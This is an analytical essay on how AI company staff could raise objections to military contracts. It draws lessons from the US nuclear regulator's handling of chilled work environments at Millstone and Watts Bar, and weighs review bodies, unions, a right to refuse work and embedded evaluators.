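Most whistleblower laws help an employee only after her employer has punished her. If she wins her job back three years later, her colleagues have had that long to learn to keep quiet. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, can address this silence more directly. It can tell a plant's owner that staff are afraid to speak up, even if nobody has been fired and nothing has gone wrong.

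### How the nuclear regulator looks for fear

A scandal at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut, did much to shape the scheme. In 1992 an engineer, George Galatis, found that workers were moving hot fuel from a reactor to a storage pool sooner than the rules allowed. He pressed his managers for about two years, then went to the NRC and discovered that its officials had known about the practice for years. Time magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996, and by that spring all three reactors were out of service.

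In May 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a policy on nuclear workers' freedom to raise safety concerns. That October it ordered the owner of the Millstone nuclear plant to bring in an independent firm to oversee how it handled those concerns. The owner couldn't restart a reactor until it had satisfied the NRC on this and many other matters, and the first didn't restart until 1998. A closed reactor earns nothing, so for two years the company had a strong financial reason to make its staff feel safe raising concerns, whereas pressure from a contract usually discourages staff from raising them.

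The NRC wants plants to have a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees "feel free to raise safety concerns" with their managers and the NRC, without fear of retaliation. If a plant falls short, the NRC can send its owner a chilling-effect letter. In March 2016, it sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, about its Watts Bar plant.

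The NRC had begun looking into Watts Bar in late 2015, after inspections and complaints. In January 2016 someone told a hotline run by TVA's own inspector general that the operations department was hostile and chilled, and the inspector general passed what it learned to the NRC. After months of interviews, the regulator concluded in the letter, NRC's *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), that operators feared retaliation and didn't feel that anyone was addressing their concerns. It also had information that people outside the control room had exerted "undue influence" on the operators, but it had not found any serious safety violations.

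TVA had 30 days to send a plan. The NRC asked it to have people from outside the department assess the problem, to check whether other departments had it too, and to say how it would measure whether its remedies worked. TVA also had to explain what it would do about the past performance of its programme for employees' concerns. The NRC asked TVA to tell the workforce about the letter promptly, which took almost no effort and let any operator who thought he was the only one afraid know that others were too.

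TVA accepted much of the criticism, acknowledging that some workers may have felt intimidated, or felt that managers were putting production ahead of safety, while it prepared to start a second reactor (Electricity Forum, *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment*). But conditions were slow to improve. That summer NRC inspectors met 136 workers in 17 focus groups and found that the problem extended beyond the operations department. In April 2017, nearly 13 months after the letter, TVA's inspector general concluded that the plant still lacked a proper safety culture (Lochbaum, 2017, *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*). After mediation that June, the NRC issued an order in which TVA agreed to many corrective actions. TVA was still briefing the regulator on its progress in October 2018 (Southeast Compact Commission, *Public Meeting Held Re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar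 Nuclear Power Plant*).

TVA had also tried before. When the letter arrived, TVA was still under an earlier NRC order about similar problems at all three of its nuclear stations.

The NRC was therefore better at detecting fear among workers than at ending it, partly because workers could take their concerns directly to the agency. From 2012 to 2015, it received 54 safety concerns from people at Watts Bar, more than from any other American plant but one, according to *Watts Bar leads the nation with most nuclear plant safety complaints* (2016). As with company hotlines, a high number could result from problems at the plant or from workers' trust in the channel, and here both may have contributed. Still, according to a post from the NRC's own blog, republished by Kearney (2016), some employees in several such cases might have been reluctant to talk even to the NRC.

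The NRC asked whether the operators felt free to raise concerns, and it didn't have to decide whether those concerns were justified. This is the most useful feature for AI companies, because an outside body could ask the same of engineers on a military contract without ruling on the contract itself. But the NRC's scheme covers only safety. It doesn't help an operator who believes the country should give up nuclear power, and an engineer who opposes lawful surveillance would be in much the same position unless the rules were written more broadly.

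### What AI companies promise

AI companies have no such regulator, so their staff depend mainly on channels the companies run. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the row over its exit agreements, and has an anonymous hotline. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its main safety commitments, let staff report breaches of it anonymously. Google says it has safe channels for concerns about ethics and misconduct. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required the largest developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on the company's response to a report.

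Outsiders have mostly been able to judge whether these policies are public, which is weak evidence of whether they work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded seven companies in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. This matches the AI Whistleblower Initiative's finding.

These channels exist mainly for reports that someone has broken a law or a company rule, or that a model could cause a catastrophe. In describing them, none of the companies promises a hearing to an employee who objects to a customer's lawful use. An "any lawful use" contract also reduces what staff can report. If a company's usage policy bans a form of surveillance, an engineer who learns that a customer is doing it can report a breach, but once the company exempts the military from the policy, the same surveillance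 by the military no longer breaches it.

Anonymity may not help much either. If only six people have worked on a classified contract, their manager can probably guess which of them wrote a detailed complaint about it. A vaguer complaint would hide the writer better but give an investigator less to check. Executives can also ignore an unsigned email as easily as a signed one, so even perfect anonymity wouldn't make an objection more likely to change anything.

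### A review body that executives can overrule

Alex Turner, the safety researcher who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, tried to make objections harder to ignore. The proposal he sent to Demis Hassabis, which he later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, sets two limits on government work. A company's AI may not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and it may not sift bulk data to build profiles of people who aren't already under investigation.

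A seven-member review body would check contracts against these limits. Four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with the public sector, and one from another field, such as the law of war. The two from the public-sector teams would not review their own team's deals. The body would have ten business days to review a sensitive contract before the company signed it, and could take ten more.

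The body couldn't block a contract. If it found that a contract broke a limit, only the chief scientist or the chief executive could approve it anyway, and he would have to explain the decision to the body in writing within 30 days. Every year the body would tell all the company's AI staff how many times executives had overruled it and whether it still disagreed. Executives could dissolve the body, but only after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. A similar rule would have given Google's staff a month's warning before the company deleted its ban on weapons in 2025.

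Suppose an engineer at such a company suspects that the tool she maintains will help choose targets. She could report her suspicion, anonymously if she liked, to staff with no stake in defence sales, who would have ten business days to assess it. She could also ask for the project's official status, and the company wouldn't tell her manager that she had asked. If she learned that the body had found a breach and executives had overruled it, the company couldn't make her keep working on the project.

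This proposal would most help employees who don't know what their company has agreed to. It would also somewhat help those who think objecting is futile, since someone would have to consider their objection and a named executive would have to answer the body's finding. But it relies on executives being embarrassed by a number in an annual report, and that may not be enough, since Google signed the Pentagon deal after more than 600 of its staff had asked it not to.

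Its protection against retaliation is weaker. An employee who thought her manager had punished her could complain to the body's chair, who would record the complaint. A pattern of complaints would trigger a notice to staff, but the chair couldn't reverse a demotion. Turner's plan would also have a company lawyer sit in on the body's discussions so that its findings would be legally privileged, meaning a court couldn't force the company to hand them over. Executives would be more likely to accept the plan with that protection, but if the engineer sued over her dismissal, she might be unable to obtain the finding that proved her right.

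The Pentagon would probably have rejected the two limits. Turner's proposal allows sensitive uses only where the company can monitor them and suspend service within 72 hours, which rules out isolated classified networks. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he agrees that the Pentagon would have refused and that xAI would still have supplied its models. He thinks Google could have walked away, and that it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier.

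A company could set up the review body now, without the Pentagon's permission, to advise on contracts it has already signed. The government might still object to how the body would handle classified work. Two or three members with security clearances would read the secret details and give the other members an unclassified opinion. Turner argues that this opinion belongs to the company, but a government lawyer could well disagree.

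### Trusting someone at the table

Hassabis has reason to doubt that these safeguards would work. After Google bought DeepMind, he spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would keep its most powerful AI safe without anyone having to trust Google, and he failed. In a passage from the book *The Infinity Machine* that Turner quotes, he says that even a board set up to govern safety would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". A charter would be no better, because people writing it years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. He decided instead to earn the trust of Google's leaders, so that he would be included in the discussion when a safety question came up.

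The ethics board that Google promised DeepMind met once. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its chief executive's willingness to hold to a written policy under threat seems to have mattered most.

Turner replies that a person at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with worse incentives. Such a person owns shares, likes his colleagues and thinks of himself as part of the company, and nobody outside the room can see what he did there. Turner also notes that Hassabis had a seat at the table throughout the Pentagon negotiations, yet Google's contract reportedly contains no binding limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Andreas Kirsch, who worked at DeepMind until October, reached the same conclusion in his essay *Trust is not Governance*.

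Turner admits that Hassabis may have averted something worse, and nobody outside the negotiations can rule that out. But Hassabis's approach does little for other employees even if it works. Someone who trusts him to object on her behalf has less reason to do it herself, and she can't check whether he did. Her trust also depends on his staying in his job. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), by early August Hassabis was giving up his post as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman, and Jeff Dean, the other executive Turner had looked to, was leaving to start a company. Turner's proposal at least provides for a departure, since the chair of the review body would take over the chief scientist's powers if he left.

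### A union and the right to refuse

Staff at DeepMind's London office have turned to a union for protection that doesn't depend on any executive. One of them told The National that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and that the communications team gave "non-answers" to questions at staff meetings (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). They also want an independent ethics body, a renewed weapons pledge and a right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

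Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily in May, but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. After those talks, the unions applied for a ballot on 12 November. The result would legally bind Google, according to Bot Mutiny. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote that employees would vote soon, and that the unions would win if more people voted yes than no. A different union, Prospect, has reached an agreement that lets it talk to Google's employees across Britain (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). Prospect can use this access to recruit members, but the agreement doesn't give it the right to bargain for them.

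Winning the ballot might not get staff what they want. The unions asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy is understood to fall outside collective bargaining. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now argues employees can't negotiate over which contracts or technologies they work on. The unions could answer that a right to refuse certain tasks is a condition of employment, much like a right to refuse night shifts. It would be harder to argue that cancelling the Pentagon contract is one. Google could also agree to more than the law requires, and staff have some power to make it do so because they are hard to replace.

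The right to refuse would let an employee object for a much smaller benefit. In the earlier example, a researcher faced an expected loss of $75,000 and had a 0.5% chance of stopping a sale, so objecting made sense only if stopping the sale was worth at least $15 million to her. If she only wants to be moved to other work, and her contract guarantees it, she is almost certain to succeed. Objecting then makes sense if the move is worth about $75,000 to her, or about $15,000 if the guarantee also cuts her risk of retaliation from 5% to 1%.

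A right to refuse military work would give an employee much less than the power to stop the sale, which would still go ahead. That is also why the right might survive pressure from a customer. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 lets doctors and nurses refuse to take part in abortions, and hospitals still provide them. An AI company could similarly give the military work to people who don't mind it, including staff in California whom a London union doesn't represent. The right would threaten a contract only if too many of the people needed for the work refused.

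A right to transfer off military projects could make those projects less safe. If everyone with doubts leaves, those who remain may be the least likely to notice a problem or complain about one. A company that offers this right would do well to keep asking the employees who have used it what worried them.

### Would evaluators inside the company listen?

Dario Amodei proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Similarly, under the nuclear scheme, the NRC stations its own inspectors at each operating plant, where any worker can talk to them.

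Amodei made the proposal as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development. Assessing a new model's dangers is a different job from hearing an engineer's objection to a customer. To do the second job, an evaluator would need to see the contracts, talk to staff in private and report to someone other than the executives who signed the deal. For classified work, the evaluator would also need a clearance, and the Pentagon decides who gets access to its networks.

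An evaluator also needs to be hard to remove. The NRC's inspectors work for the government, so a nuclear plant's owner can't remove them. If an AI company can end an evaluator's access at any time, the evaluator has a good reason to avoid a dispute over the company's biggest customer. Boeing engineers who checked designs for the aviation regulator had a similar problem, because Boeing paid them.

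Evaluators could still offer more modest help with technical objections. Suppose an employee knows that a model misidentifies people once in 20 tries. If an outside evaluator measures and reports the same error rate, she can point to his figure instead of being the only source of bad news. That wouldn't help a colleague who thinks the model shouldn't identify protesters at all.

### Could the Pentagon just buy from someone else?

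Each of these measures has to work despite a customer that would rather not deal with it. The table gives a rough judgement of which causes of silence each measure would address if a company or government seriously adopted it.

| Measure | Fear | Futility | Not knowing about the deal | What a large customer could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator like the NRC | Helps, slowly | Helps somewhat | Little effect | Lobby for an exemption |
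| Company reporting channel | Helps somewhat | Little effect | Little effect | Demand terms that leave less to report |
| Turner's review body | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat | Helps a lot | Reject the limits or restrict access to secrets |
| Trusted executive | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | Little effect | Press the executive, or wait for a successor |
| Right to refuse work | Helps somewhat | Helps only with her own work | Little effect | Ask for other staff |
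| Embedded evaluators | Helps with technical objections | Little effect | Little effect | Keep them out of classified work |

The measures that do least to help objections change a company's decisions are also the ones a government customer has least reason to oppose. The Pentagon loses nothing if an engineer can report a concern anonymously or move to another team, but it may lose a tool it relies on if her objection can stop a sale. Officials were wary of Google because its staff had protested, so a company that gave employees power over contracts could expect to lose some contracts to a rival that didn't.

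Even a short delay could lose a company a contract. Suppose two companies offer equally good models, but one needs four weeks for an internal review and the other can sign on Monday. An official with a deadline will choose the second, and executives at the first will wonder whether they need the review. If both had to wait four weeks, neither would lose the contract by waiting. This is the main argument for common rules. The nuclear scheme works this way, because the NRC expects the same of every plant and no owner can gain an advantage by being allowed to frighten its operators out of objecting.

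The companies could agree on such rules among themselves, but the government might accuse them of illegal collusion if they jointly refused to sell on its terms. Individual contracts are a poor substitute. The Pentagon reportedly made its AI deals through flexible agreements outside the main federal purchasing rules, according to Lawfare, a site about law and national security, so the safeguards would depend on what each company can negotiate. Hassabis has proposed a standards body within the US government that would cover every company making a frontier model, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. That body could, in principle, require all of them to give staff a protected way to object to a contract.

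The Pentagon would still have other options. It could run a model that anyone may download and use, without involving the developer's staff, though such a model might be less capable than the best ones. It could also ask Congress to exempt military work, as California exempted lawful federal activity from SB 53.

Common rules would also require the government to restrain itself as a customer. An administration that punished Anthropic for refusing its terms may be reluctant to do that, but Congress has imposed such restraints before. Its ban on retaliation by military contractors applies to all of them, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by changing suppliers. At Hanford, where the Energy Department was the only customer, a separate federal board set up by Congress had the authority to say publicly that the project's staff were discouraged from raising safety concerns.
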